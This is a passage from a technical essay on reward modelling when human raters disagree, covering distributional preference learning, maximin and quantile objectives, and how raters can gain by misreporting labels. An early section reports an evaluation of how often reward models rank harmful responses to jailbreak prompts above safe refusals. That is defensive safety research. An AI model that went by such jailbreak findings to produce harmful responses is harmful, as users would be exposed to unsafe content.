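They started from an existing collection of ChatGPT and Claude responses to jailbreak prompts, each labelled by whether the chatbot had behaved well. They kept the prompts where one chatbot had behaved well and the other badly, which gave 187 pairs of responses, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one. They also measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness labels, because a reward model that always scored refusals highest would pass the jailbreak test but be useless.

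| Reward model | Training labels | Score used | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both, mixed | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both, mixed | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both, mixed | 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
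| Categorical DPL | Both, mixed | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL | Both, mixed | 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on mixed labels preferred the harmful response in 47 of the 187 pairs. The two DPL models did worse when responses were compared by mean reward, preferring the harmful one in 57 and 60 pairs. Using a low quantile instead reduced these counts to 38 and 25, while helpfulness accuracy fell by two points for one model and stayed the same for the other. The improvement over the standard model from 47 to 38 could be chance, but the improvement to 25 is harder to explain that way.

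The stop-sign example shows how the quantile helps. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful answer a higher mean than the refusal, but also a higher variance, because the answer is judged differently under the two labelling criteria. At the 0.01-quantile, the refusal scored higher.

This experiment tested how a reward model ranks two existing responses, but it did not train a policy. Training would search through many more responses and might find some whose predicted low end is too high. The disagreement came from mixed labelling instructions, half of them applied by GPT-3.5, and the experiment included no insincere raters. Caution was also the right choice in every jailbreak pair. The grant advice is contested too, but there caution does low-income students a lot of harm, and neither of the two measures identifies such cases.

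### Keeping a set of reward functions

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) object in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* that DPL can't show whether a burden is shared or falls on the same people each time, because it describes one response at a time. If half the population hates each of two consecutive actions, the distributions can be the same whether or not it is the same half.

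Their method, Pareto optimal preference learning (POPL), keeps a set of complete reward functions and does not reduce them to one summary during training. It starts with a random pool of candidate functions and selects survivors as follows:

1. Put the labels in random order.
2. Go through them one at a time and discard the candidates that rank the pair wrongly, unless that would discard every remaining candidate.
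3. Stop when one candidate remains or the labels run out, and put a remaining candidate into the next pool.

The procedure repeats these steps with a new random order until the next pool is full. It then makes small random changes to the survivors and starts again.

When two labels conflict, the one that comes first in the random order prevails. If low-income students supply 20% of the labels on the grant response, one of their labels comes first about 20% of the time. Roughly a fifth of the surviving candidates should then favour the grant, provided the pool contains some candidates with each view.

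A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate satisfies all the same labels plus at least one more. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues proved that, when labels contain no noise, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal. However, a Pareto-optimal candidate may not represent any group.

On the 187 jailbreak pairs, POPL scored the harmful response higher 17.6% of the time when it averaged its functions, and 15.0% of the time when it used their 10th percentile. Helpfulness accuracy was about 66% in both cases. Even without risk aversion, then, POPL's average did better than the standard model, although categorical DPL's low quantile still had the lowest rate of any model trained on mixed labels. A developer can also pick a suitable function from POPL's set for each user. But if one policy has to serve everyone, the developer must combine the functions, and still has to choose between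 an average and a percentile.

### Policies trained for the worst-off type

Chakraborty and colleagues trained policies by first sorting raters into types with expectation–maximisation, assigning each rater entirely to one type. In each round of training, they then found the type with the lowest average reward under the current policy and took one reinforcement-learning step to raise that type's reward.

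In a small experiment, the language model GPT-2 wrote film reviews for simulated raters, 80% of whom preferred positive reviews and 20% short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin policy's reviews were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the result is weak evidence about how the method handles raters who want opposite things.

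A larger experiment used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 acting as the raters. Each of the three datasets had two groups, A and B, with different preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, rated the trained model's response better than the original model's.

| Training | Set 1, A | Set 1, B | Set 2, A | Set 2, B | Set 3, A | Set 3, B |
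|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward model, ten A raters per B rater | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

When group A outnumbered group B ten to one, single-reward training left group B worse off than no training. However, the maximin policy seems to have learned from groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, maximin gained 1 to 2 points for group A and 2 to 8 for group B. The test used only 50 prompts, so the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points, though all six differences favour maximin.

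Small groups are a problem for maximin too. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority's results came near the majority's only when its share reached about 20%, as in the original experiment. Each type's reward model learns only from that type's labels, so a small type gets an inaccurate model, and maximin then optimises the policy for preferences that nobody has. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns common features from everyone's labels and gives each type its own weights on them, much as LoRe does for individual raters. This raised win rates by up to 20%.

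### Other tests of risk aversion

Several recent methods also train policies to avoid bad outcomes, but the spread they measure does not come from raters. Liu and colleagues trained one policy that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can set the level of caution without retraining. It performed about as well as policies trained for a single level. The worst cases in this method are the policy's lowest-scoring responses to a prompt, according to one reward model. A response that half the raters hate may not count among them if the reward model gives it a high score.

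*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) penalises variance across up to 17 scoring criteria, so that a high score for correctness can't make up for a low score for safety. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.254, compared with 0.207 for another method of combining rewards. This is good evidence that penalising variance can improve a trained policy. But the criteria came with the task, whereas a developer who wants to protect groups of raters has to infer the groups' rewards first.

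Dorka used a predicted reward distribution directly. Dorka trained two policies from the same 8-billion-parameter model, one on the mean and the other on

$$\mathbb E\big[-e^{-\lambda U_a}\big],$$

which penalises low rewards heavily. Here $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. The cautious policy ended with higher values for the 5% to 25% quantiles and a similar mean. The reward model that guided the training also supplied these figures, so they show that the optimisation worked, and leave open whether people would have found fewer responses terrible.

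Human ratings are available for a method that leaves the policy alone. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, generate several candidate responses and choose among them by

$$V_\beta(a)=-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-\beta U_a}\big],$$

which ranks responses in the same order as Dorka's objective when $\beta=\lambda$. For a normal distribution it equals $\mu-\beta\sigma^2/2$. Their most successful version finds the candidates that come close to the best $V_\beta$ and picks the one with the least disagreement.

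On the fifth of prompts where people disagreed most, this version had an average human score of 8.34, compared with 7.62 for choosing the candidate with the highest estimated mean. The average over the worst tenth of those prompts rose from 6.10 to 7.60. On the fifth of prompts where people disagreed least, 80% of comparisons were ties.

The cautious rule improved the average, so the estimated means must have contained errors. With accurate estimates, no rule could beat choosing the candidate with the highest mean. Zou and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect such errors: the more raters disagree about a response, the more ratings it takes to estimate its mean. Part of the benefit of avoiding contested responses may therefore come from avoiding overrated ones, which has little to do with protecting the people who dislike contested responses.

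### The worst case depends on each rater's zero point

Comparisons don't determine each rater's zero point, so maximising the worst-off person's reward can give different answers for the same labels. In the grant example, hiding the information is worth 0 to everyone and showing it is worth −1 to the worst-off person, so this objective favours hiding it.

Subtracting 10 from both of the low-income students' rewards makes showing the information worth 0 to them and hiding it −10, without changing their labels. The worst outcome is then −1 for showing and −10 for hiding, so the worst case now favours showing. A 0.01-quantile and an average of the worst 1% switch in the same way. A maximin policy that can randomise would go from never showing the information to showing it 10 times out of 11 (ignoring the penalty for departing from the original model). The ordinary average favours showing by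 1.2 points both before and after the change.

The same ambiguity affects DPL. One categorical fit described earlier gives the grant response a 20% chance of the highest utility and an 80% chance of the lowest, with the rival fixed at the second-lowest. Another fixes the grant response at the second-highest utility and gives the rival a 20% chance of the lowest and an 80% chance of the highest. The grant response wins 20% of comparisons under both fits, so their training loss is identical. But the low quantile favours the rival under the first fit and the grant response under the second. Labels on further responses may rule out some fits, but they can't reveal each rater's zero point.

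Zou and colleagues note that adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the gap between the mean and $V_\beta$. This holds when the constant is the same for every rater. In the grant example, only the low-income students' rewards change. With $\beta=1$, the gap for hiding the information rises from 0 to 6.4, and the gap for showing it falls from 2.0 to 0.1.

The theorem of Shirali and colleagues that only weighted sums survive such shifts therefore excludes much more than maximin. It covers any rule $f$ that turns the types' rewards for a response into one score. If the ranking must be the same for every set of rewards consistent with the labels, then under mild conditions the rule is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant:

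$$f(r_1,\dots,r_K)=c+\sum_k w_k r_k.$$

To see why, suppose that a gain of 10 for low-income students outweighs a loss of 1 for the others. Changing the zero points can make either group look well off or badly off without changing any labels, so the gain must outweigh the loss however well off each group is. A weighted sum satisfies this condition, but maximin violates it because it gives all its weight to whoever is worst off. The theorem also excludes Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards together, and the same reasoning excludes low quantiles and averages of the worst cases.

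Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights for all users because they think unequal weights need a strong justification. A developer who wants to protect a minority could still give it extra weight. This would not depend on anyone's zero point, though the weights would still depend on the scale of each group's rewards. In the grant example, showing the information wins if low-income students have more than 1/11 of the total weight, and they already have 20%.

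### Choosing a baseline openly

Defenders of worst-case objectives can reply that a developer may choose the zero point and disclose the choice. One natural choice is to measure every type's reward as a gain or loss relative to a particular response. Labels provide information about such differences. Shirali and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rules that score a response from its own rewards, without reference to others.

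The choice of baseline then matters a great deal. The zero points below are all consistent with the same labels. Each cell gives the value for low-income students, then the value for the rest.

| Zero point | Showing | Hiding | Better worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response without the information | 10, −1 | 0, 0 | Hiding |
| The response with the information | 0, 0 | −10, 1 | Showing |
| Each type's favourite response | 0, −1 | −10, 0 | Showing |
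| Each type's average over both responses | 5, −0.5 | −5, 0.5 | Showing |

If the baseline is what the chatbot already does, maximising the worst case rules out any change that would hurt even one type, however small its loss and however large the gain to others. Measuring from each type's favourite response avoids this. The objective then minimises the largest loss that any type suffers by not getting its favourite, but the result depends on which responses are available.

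*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses a reference policy as an explicit baseline and aims to make a new policy no more likely than the baseline to exceed any given level of harm. In its experiments, harmlessness improved over methods that control only average harm, and helpfulness remained competitive. The harm distribution again covers the policy's outputs, not different raters' views of them.

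Developers can also ask for scores on a common scale, as Zou and colleagues did. Unlike a comparison, a score of 3 out of 10 gives information about a zero point, provided that raters use the scale in the same way. If they do not, a harsh rater who scores everything low will look worst off whatever the system does, and a maximin objective will keep prioritising her scores.

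## Can a rater still gain by misreporting when one policy serves everyone?

When one policy serves everyone, the developer has to turn a spread of utilities, or a set of individual reward functions, into a single choice of response. The developer can use a low quantile, an average over known raters or maximin, but under each, some rater can gain by misreporting. With maximin, for example, a harsh rater can sway the policy by accident, and a rater who knows how the system works could do it on purpose.

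### The five-rater vote with a distributional model

In the five-rater vote, two raters who favoured $b$ falsely ranked $a$ below $c$. A mean-and-variance DPL model fitted to these labels still gives $a$ the highest mean, but also by far the widest distribution, which pulls its low quantile down.

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | 0.01-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 25 | 100 | −208 |
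| *b* | 0 | 1 | −2.3 |
| *c* | −3.3 | 1 | −5.6 |

The trick therefore fails if the developer ranks responses by their means, but it works if the developer ranks them by the 0.01-quantile, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did to counter jailbreaks. In this fit, $b$ wins at every quantile below 40%, the two raters' share of the labels.

With honest labels, $a$ beats $b$ 60% of the time and both always beat $c$. A model can fit those labels by giving $a$ a slightly higher mean than $b$ and the same spread, so $a$ wins at every quantile. It could also fit them by giving either response a much wider spread than the other, because the labels show only that raters disagree about how the two compare.

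The false labels remove this ambiguity. In them, $b$ always beats $c$, yet $a$ does equally well against both. That is possible only if the gap between $b$ and $c$ is large compared with their spreads and small compared with the spread of $a$. The fit keeps improving as the spread of $a$ grows relative to the other two.

This example doesn't prove a general result, and its details depend on the version of DPL. The categorical version can match the false labels exactly by giving $a$ a 60% chance of the highest utility and a 40% chance of the lowest, with $b$ and $c$ fixed in between. Ranking by a low quantile again selects $b$. Ranking by the mean doesn't reliably protect against the misreporting either, because on a scale from 0 to 1, $a$ now has a mean of 0.6, and $b$ has a higher mean if the model happens to place it above 0.6.

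The majority can lie too, by reporting $a$, $c$, $b$. Under Borda count, $a$ still won by one point when both groups lied. The categorical model can fit those labels exactly by fixing $c$ in the middle of the scale and placing $a$ at the top with probability 0.6 and $b$ at the top with probability 0.4, each otherwise at the bottom. Ranking responses by a low quantile then puts $c$ first, although all five raters consider it the worst response.

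### A near-veto for small groups

The 40% threshold in the first fit is one case of a general pattern. Suppose raters agree about a rival response, so that DPL gives it a fixed utility. If raters prefer the rival to $a$ in a share $g$ of labels, a model that fits the labels must place a share $g$ of $a$'s distribution below that utility. If $g > \alpha$, the $\alpha$-quantile of $a$ also falls below it. At $\alpha=0.01$, $a$ must win at least 99% of its comparisons with the rival to rank above it.

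The mean-and-variance version has the same threshold, regardless of how much the other raters like $a$. If 98% of labels prefer $a$, the model puts $a$'s mean 2.05 standard deviations above the rival. The quantile rule then subtracts 2.33 standard deviations, so $a$ scores below the rival. With 99.5% support, $a$ would score just above it.

A protective rule should do this when a response would seriously hurt 2% of people. But labels do not record strength of preference, so 2% who only slightly prefer the rival have the same power. This power depends on the rival looking uncontested, because the means matter again if both responses have wide distributions. The group can improve its chances by ranking $a$ below every other response, as the two raters did.

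Voting theorists have studied a more measured form of veto. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) describes a principle under which $k$ of $n$ voters, acting together, can veto

$$\Big\lceil \frac{mk}{n}\Big\rceil-1$$

of $m$ candidates, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 raters and 101 responses, two raters can veto exactly two responses. Under the 0.01-quantile, the same two raters could in principle veto 100. They would prefer one response, $f$, to all the others in every comparison. If the remaining 98 raters all ranked $f$ last, DPL could fit those comparisons by fixing $f$ at the second-lowest utility and giving every other response a 2% chance of the lowest. The low quantile would then select $f$.

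A proportional veto would limit that power, but raters could still gain by lying. In the five-rater vote, any two or three raters acting together can veto one response. With honest rankings, all five veto $c$, and both $a$ and $b$ remain acceptable. If the minority of two falsely puts $a$ last, it vetoes $a$ while the majority vetoes $c$, and only $b$ remains. If the majority then falsely puts $b$ last, only $c$ remains. *Computing the proportional veto core* shows that a pessimist, who judges a set of acceptable candidates by its worst member, can efficiently work out how to manipulate the result.

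*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) extended the principle from single winners to complete rankings, which are closer to what a reward model produces. In this version, a group's objection limits how high a candidate can be placed.

A small group would find the veto harder to use against a real reward model. Most pairs get only one label, so the model cannot detect that 2% of raters dislike a particular response. The group would have to label many similar responses the same way before the model learned the pattern.

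### Averages and maximin with known raters

The five raters' trick relied on a single pooled set of labels. A rater can still gain by misreporting when the developer knows who supplied each label, fits a separate reward function for each rater, and combines the functions afterwards. Kleine Buening and colleagues give two small examples, one for the average and one for maximin.

Both use the responses $a=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $b=(\tfrac34,0)$, each described by two features. A rater's reward for a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for that feature. The first rater's true weights are $(1,0)$, so she values only the first feature and prefers $b$. She reports $(1,-1)$, as though she disliked the second feature. The developer has enough labels to estimate every reported reward function perfectly.

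| | Reward for *a* | Reward for *b* | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater, honest (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 | |
| First rater, false (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 | |
| **Average**, other rater (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 | |
| Average if the first rater is honest | 0.50 | 0.375 | *a* |
| Average if she lies | 0.25 | 0.375 | *b* |
| **Maximin**, other rater (½, ½) | 0.50 | 0.375 | |
| Lowest reward if the first rater is honest | 0.50 | 0.375 | *a* |
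| Lowest reward if she lies | 0 | 0.375 | *b* |

In both cases, lying raises the first rater's true payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. In the averaging example, the other rater's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0, and the true average falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The maximin example applies to the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, which trains for the worst-off type. In that example, the lie makes the first rater look like the worst-off, although $a$ would have given both raters the same reward.

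The false report is the same in both examples, but it works for different reasons. An average depends on how strongly each rater prefers one response to the other, and the lie triples her apparent preference for $b$ from 0.25 to 0.75. Reporting $(3,0)$, which expresses her real tastes at three times their strength, would have the same effect. Under maximin she has to appear badly off with $a$, so reporting $(3,0)$ would fail because it would make her look better off with either response.

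The maximin calculation assumes that the policy always gives one response. Given the false report, a policy that can randomise would choose $b$ with probability 4/7, which equalises the two reported rewards. The first rater's true payoff would then be 0.64, still an improvement. A more extreme report of $(1,-3)$ would raise the probability of $b$ to 80% and her payoff to 0.7.

Whether this lie works also depends on the zero point. In the example, every rater's zero is a response with neither feature, which is worth nothing to anyone. If the developer instead measured everyone's rewards from response $a$, the other rater would lose 0.125 from a move to $b$, whatever the first rater claimed. But every rater could then block any departure from $a$. With a third response available, a rater who preferred both alternatives to $a$ could falsely reject the less attractive one to try to get the other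 chosen.

### Exaggerating by answering more consistently

Raters report their weights only indirectly, through their choices. With her true weights, the first rater would choose $b$ over $a$ 56% of the time. She can imitate the false weights on this pair without reversing her preference, by choosing $b$ 68% of the time.

A rater who chooses $b$ 95% of the time instead of 73% appears to prefer it by 2.9 instead of 1. Suppose one rater prefers $b$ by 1 and two others prefer $a$ by 1. If all three choose at the rates the model predicts, $a$ leads by about 0.33 on average. If the first rater instead picks $b$ 95% of the time, $b$ leads by about 0.3, even though each of the other two prefers $a$ as strongly as she prefers $b$.

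The model cannot distinguish this kind of exaggeration from careful labelling. To simulate better labelling, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likewise raises the rate of correct choices without changing the rewards.

Gölz and colleagues explain that strength of preference is measurable because raters make errors. A model that can tell raters apart can use these errors to weigh a few strong preferences against many weak ones, but raters control how noisy their choices are.

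Raters can also gain by exaggerating when their labels are pooled. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that chooses between two responses using the probabilities from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the policy faces the same mix of prompts in training and in use. On average, such a policy serves people exactly as well as a system that picks a rater at random for each question and copies her choice.

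For a single pair, this makes the gain easy to calculate. If a rater supplies a share $\lambda$ of the labels, truly prefers $b$ by $\Delta$, and answers as though she preferred it by $\nu\Delta$, she gains

$$\lambda\,\Delta\,\big[\sigma(\nu\Delta)-\sigma(\Delta)\big].$$

With $\Delta=1$ and $\nu=3$, her own rate of choosing $b$ rises by 22 percentage points. The policy then chooses $b$ 4.4 points more often if she supplies a fifth of the labels, and 0.02 points more often if she supplies one in a thousand. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever the others report, every rater gains more from some exaggeration than from honesty. They also prove that no report is best, because a stronger exaggeration always gains slightly more.

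Their other result, by contrast, is that the same training procedure is strategyproof if every rater already chooses without error, because raters then have no way to exaggerate their preferences. Each vote for a response makes the policy more likely to choose it, so voting against one's preference can only hurt. This relies on a policy that reflects the split in the labels. The five raters also chose without error, but their policy always gave the top-scoring response, and two of them gained by reversing a preference.

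It is debatable whether consistent answering is a lie. A rater who always picks the response she slightly prefers says nothing false about which one she likes better. Kleine Buening and colleagues would count it as misreporting, because her labels no longer follow the probabilities implied by her true rewards. A developer could hardly forbid it, since labelling instructions usually ask for this kind of care.

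If everyone exaggerated, though, the average would lose its advantage over a vote. In the Pell Grant example, the low-income students' gain of 10 outweighs the high-income majority's loss of 1. Suppose the reward model caps every gap at 10 and the high-income students learn to reject the information every time. Their apparent loss grows from 1 to 10, and the average falls from 1.2 to −6. The low-income students cannot exaggerate in response because their gain is already at the cap.

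The developer could rescale each rater's rewards so that everyone has the same overall spread. A rater who was equally consistent on every question would then gain nothing from her consistency. But a rater could still answer carelessly on pairs that mattered little to her and consistently on the few she wanted to influence, so that those few made up more of her fixed spread.

### How much damage one rater can do

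Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the benefit a policy could have provided under Pessimistic Social Welfare. This method estimates each rater's rewards and maximises a cautious estimate of the average. A method that is not strategyproof can still produce good policies if the profitable lies do little harm.

The construction uses three features and limits the overall size of the weights in each report. For example, suppose there are 101 raters and the limit is 10. A hundred of them care slightly about the first feature, with a weight of 0.1. The last rater cares only about the second feature, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about the third.

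| | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response *a* | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
| Response *b* | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

If everyone is honest, $a$ wins with a total reward of 9.999, and the last rater gets nothing. Suppose she instead claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 10. Her report alone gives $b$ a reward of 9.9995, slightly more than the total for $a$, so the policy switches to $b$. She gains 0.01, but the total true reward falls from about 10 to 0.01.

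Pooled labels would have resisted this attack. When honest, each of the hundred raters chooses $a$ over $b$ about 52.5% of the time. Even if the last rater always chooses $b$, 52% of all labels still favour $a$, and a Bradley–Terry model ranks it first. She can move the pooled share by at most about one percentage point. Her misreporting is more effective when the developer estimates her rewards separately, because always choosing $b$ then produces an enormous estimated reward gap, and the average gives that gap full weight.

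The example is deliberately extreme. The hundred raters' preferences are so mild that their combined weight only just matches the largest report one person may make. If each had a weight of 1 instead of 0.1, no permitted report could outweigh their total of 100. A lower cap on reports would also reduce the damage, but it would reduce the weight of sincere strong preferences too, including those of the low-income students.

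### The cost of ruling out every lie

A developer who chooses a method that no rater can manipulate may give up much of the achievable reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any such strategyproof method has a worst case in which its total reward is at most about $1/k$ of the best possible total, and collecting more labels does not raise this limit.

The proof turns reward learning into an election. It starts with any set of $k$ voters who rank $m$ candidates, and builds a training problem with one prompt and $m$ responses, one for each candidate. Every response has its own feature, so raters can have any preferences. Each rater gives her first choice a reward of 1, her second choice slightly less than 1, and everything else almost 0. The training method picks a response, and the matching candidate wins the election. So if no rater can gain by lying to the training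 method, no voter can gain by lying in the election either.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem now applies. If the policy always gives a single response, the election must either follow one fixed voter or have at most two possible winners. Both can go badly:

- Suppose the method always follows the first rater. Let her put $a_1$ first and $a_2$ second, while everyone else puts $a_2$ first and $a_1$ last. The method chooses $a_1$, for a total reward of about 1. Response $a_2$ would have given a total of almost $k$.
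- Suppose only two responses can ever win. If all the raters agree on two other responses as their favourites, the method chooses something that is worth almost nothing to anyone.

For policies that randomise, the proof uses Gibbard's later theorem on lotteries and an example with a compromise response. Each of five raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others. They all share a second choice, the compromise, which is worth 0.99 to each and so has a total reward of 4.95. A policy that follows a randomly chosen rater always picks somebody's favourite, for a total of about 1. Adding rules that choose within a fixed pair of responses doesn't fix this, because the proof includes many possible compromises, and there is always at least one that such rules almost never choose.

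The bound describes the worst case over all possible rater preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues examined how much a strategyproof method loses on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. They estimated each participant's preferences and had the policy imitate a randomly chosen participant. In the four datasets, this lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. In theory, it can lose nearly all of it when a few people care intensely and a large majority leans weakly the other way. The Pell Grant example has this pattern, so the result from the four datasets may not hold for every prompt.

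Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a way around their own bound, using medians and a restriction on the set of possible policies.

### Knowledge, numbers and records

Most of these lies require the rater to know something about the other raters. The first rater's false report of $(1,-1)$ can backfire if there is a third response, $d=(\tfrac14,-1)$. If the other rater reports $(0,1)$, the average still selects $b$, and she gains as before. But if the other rater has no preferences, her false report makes $d$ look best, with a reported reward of 1.25. Her true reward is then 0.25, whereas an honest report would have given her 0.75.

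Raters' ignorance of one another does less to prevent exaggeration. In the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a rater gains by answering more consistently whatever the others do, so she needs no information about them. Someone trying to be conscientious might do this without any strategic aim.

Having many raters protects an average against misreporting much better than it protects the other rules. With 1,000 raters and a cap of 10, one rater at the cap can overturn the others' choice only if their average lead is about 0.01 or less, which is nearly a tie. But 50 coordinated raters could defeat a response that each of the other 950 chose 62% of the time.

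With a low-quantile objective, having many raters protects against misreporting only while the strategic group's share of raters is smaller than the quantile. With maximin over individuals, it gives no protection. In the maximin counterexample, replacing the second rater with a thousand identical ones changes nothing, because the liar still appears to be the worst off. Sorting raters into types first would dilute the liar's influence on her own type's reward function.

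Separate records can also help the developer spot an unusual rater. In the example with 101 raters, one person would appear to have an overwhelming interest in a feature that no one else cares about, which pooled labels would hide. The developer could then look into her answers or limit her influence.

Sorting good raters from bad ones by their records is harder. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each rater's judgements varied within a theme in the PluriHarms dataset, relative to a random baseline for the same rater. Most raters varied less than their baseline, but the ratios formed a continuous range, with no separate cluster of unreliable raters that a developer could remove.

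A rater who exaggerates by answering consistently would be at the good end of that range. A scheme that weights labels by their estimated quality, as *Users as Annotators* proposes, could give her extra influence.

A developer can see from the records that the first rater chose $b$ 68% of the time, but not that she would have chosen it 56% of the time if she had reported her real preferences. An unusually strong preference is suspicious only if strong preferences are implausible, and discarding every rater who has one would also discard the low-income students who need the Pell Grant.

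## Does a personalised model for each rater remove the incentive to misreport?

In the examples so far, a rater gained by misreporting because one policy served everyone. A developer could instead train a separate reward model on each rater's labels and use it only to choose the responses that rater sees. Low-income students would then get the Pell Grant advice, high-income students would not, and neither group could outvote the other.

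There is a simple argument that raters should then be honest. Given enough honest labels, the model learns a rater's true reward function up to a constant, and the policy gives her the response she values most. No false report could get her a better one, so the method is strategyproof. It also achieves the highest possible total reward. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns a single outcome shared by all voters. Park and colleagues likewise raise strategic misreporting only for the step that combines raters' models into one.

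A rater can still gain by exaggerating, because training usually penalises a policy for departing from the original language model. Suppose the original model gives responses $a$ and $b$ equally often, the penalty has a weight of 1, and a rater values $b$ 1 unit more than $a$. Her personal policy gives her $b$ 73% of the time. If she answers as though the difference were 3 units, she gets $b$ 95% of the time. Her exaggeration harms nobody else, but it weakens the penalty's protection against errors in her reward model.

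A larger problem is that few raters supply enough labels to train a model of their own. Real designs therefore share information between raters, which can give raters new reasons to misreport.

### Labels that affect other people's models

A shared-basis model describes each rater by her weights on a few common reward functions. The developer fits those functions to everyone's labels, so one rater's false labels can change other people's models. Freezing the functions, as Freedman does, can prevent new raters from affecting other people's models, because new raters then set only their own weights. The functions still depend on the original raters' labels.

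Some people can also get poor results from labelling honestly. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses recommendation systems that compress users' ratings into a few common patterns. If most users like popular items, a minority likes niche ones and the system explores little, honest ratings get majority users their favourites but leave minority users with popular items they dislike.

Suppose 90 users rate ten popular items 1 and ten niche items 0, while ten other users do the opposite. The usual measure of a pattern's strength, its singular value, is 30 for the majority's pattern and 10 for the minority's. A system that discards patterns weaker than 12 cannot represent the minority at all. If 30 majority users falsely rate the niche items 0.9, the weaker pattern's strength rises to 15, so the system keeps it and can recommend niche items to the minority. The 30 users still get popular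 items, because they rated those higher. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* gives conditions under which such false ratings help minority users and hurt nobody. The minority could also raise the strength to 15 by exaggerating their own ratings of the niche items to 1.5, if the scale allowed it.

Other designs tie each personal model to a global one. *Strategyproof Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2021) considers systems that penalise the distance between the two, which helps users who have supplied little data. It cites earlier work showing that a single strategic user can manipulate some of these systems as far as she likes with surprisingly little false data. She may want to change the global model or another user's personal model.

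Suppose ten users have supplied plenty of data, nine with tastes at 0 and one at 10. If the penalty is the squared distance, the global model is their mean, 1. The tenth user can move it to 10 by reporting 100, and new users with few labels then start with models near 10. Farhadkhani and colleagues' own method, Licchavi, replaces the squared distance with something close to the plain distance, which limits any one user's influence on the global model. They found no general guarantee that honesty is best under Licchavi, but proved that with many users, lying can improve a user's result only by a limited factor.

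Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest using the global model for decisions that affect a whole community, such as content moderation. Personalised chatbots can also have shared safety limits. If users' labels help to set those limits, a user who cares what other people are allowed to read has a reason to misreport, even if doing so makes her own model slightly worse.

Freedman's system raises a similar problem, because the personal models act as a jury that votes on answers for everyone. Its main voting rule is instant-runoff voting, which Freedman chose because adding a near-duplicate answer does not change the result. That property does not make the rule strategyproof, so a rater may gain by misreporting the preferences her model uses to vote.

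The argument for honesty also assumes that raters later use the models trained on their labels. But developers often hire raters, and a hired rater who never uses the model trained on her labels loses nothing by labelling falsely. If the developer uses that model for people who seem similar to her, her labels affect only strangers, and she may want to influence what they read.

Even when users do the labelling, they may not benefit from it. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, but *Users as Annotators* notes that the user has no incentive to answer carefully. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study with eBay users and stakeholders, found that a request to "help improve the model" emphasises the company's benefit rather than the user's. This lack of benefit seems more likely to produce careless labels than strategic ones.

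### Two models for six raters

A developer who can't train a separate model for each rater may train a few and assign each rater to one of them. Suppose a single number describes how much detail a person wants. Three raters are at 0, 0 and 3, and three more are at 20. The developer sorts them into two clusters by minimising squared distances to the cluster means, and places one model at each mean.

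If everyone is honest, the models are at 1 and 20. The rater at 3 wants the first model to be more detailed. If she labels as though her taste were 9, that model moves to (0 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3, where she wants it. She stays in the same cluster, because 9 is 6 away from the first model and 11 away from the second. To imitate a taste of 9, she might label a response with a detail level of 8 as better than one with a level of 5, although level 5 is closer to what she wants.

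| First model's position | Model | Distance for each rater at 0 | Distance for the rater at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, honest report of 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean, false report of 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Median, either report | 0 | 0 | 3 |

This lie would have no effect if the model were placed at the cluster's median, because the median of 0, 0 and 3 is 0, and so is the median of 0, 0 and 9.

With the mean, the rater does not need to know the others' exact tastes to gain from exaggerating. Any exaggerated report up to about 10.3 brings the model closer to 3 than an honest report would. Above that, the clusters change. If she reported 11, the best clustering would group her with the three raters at 20 and give her a model at 17.75.

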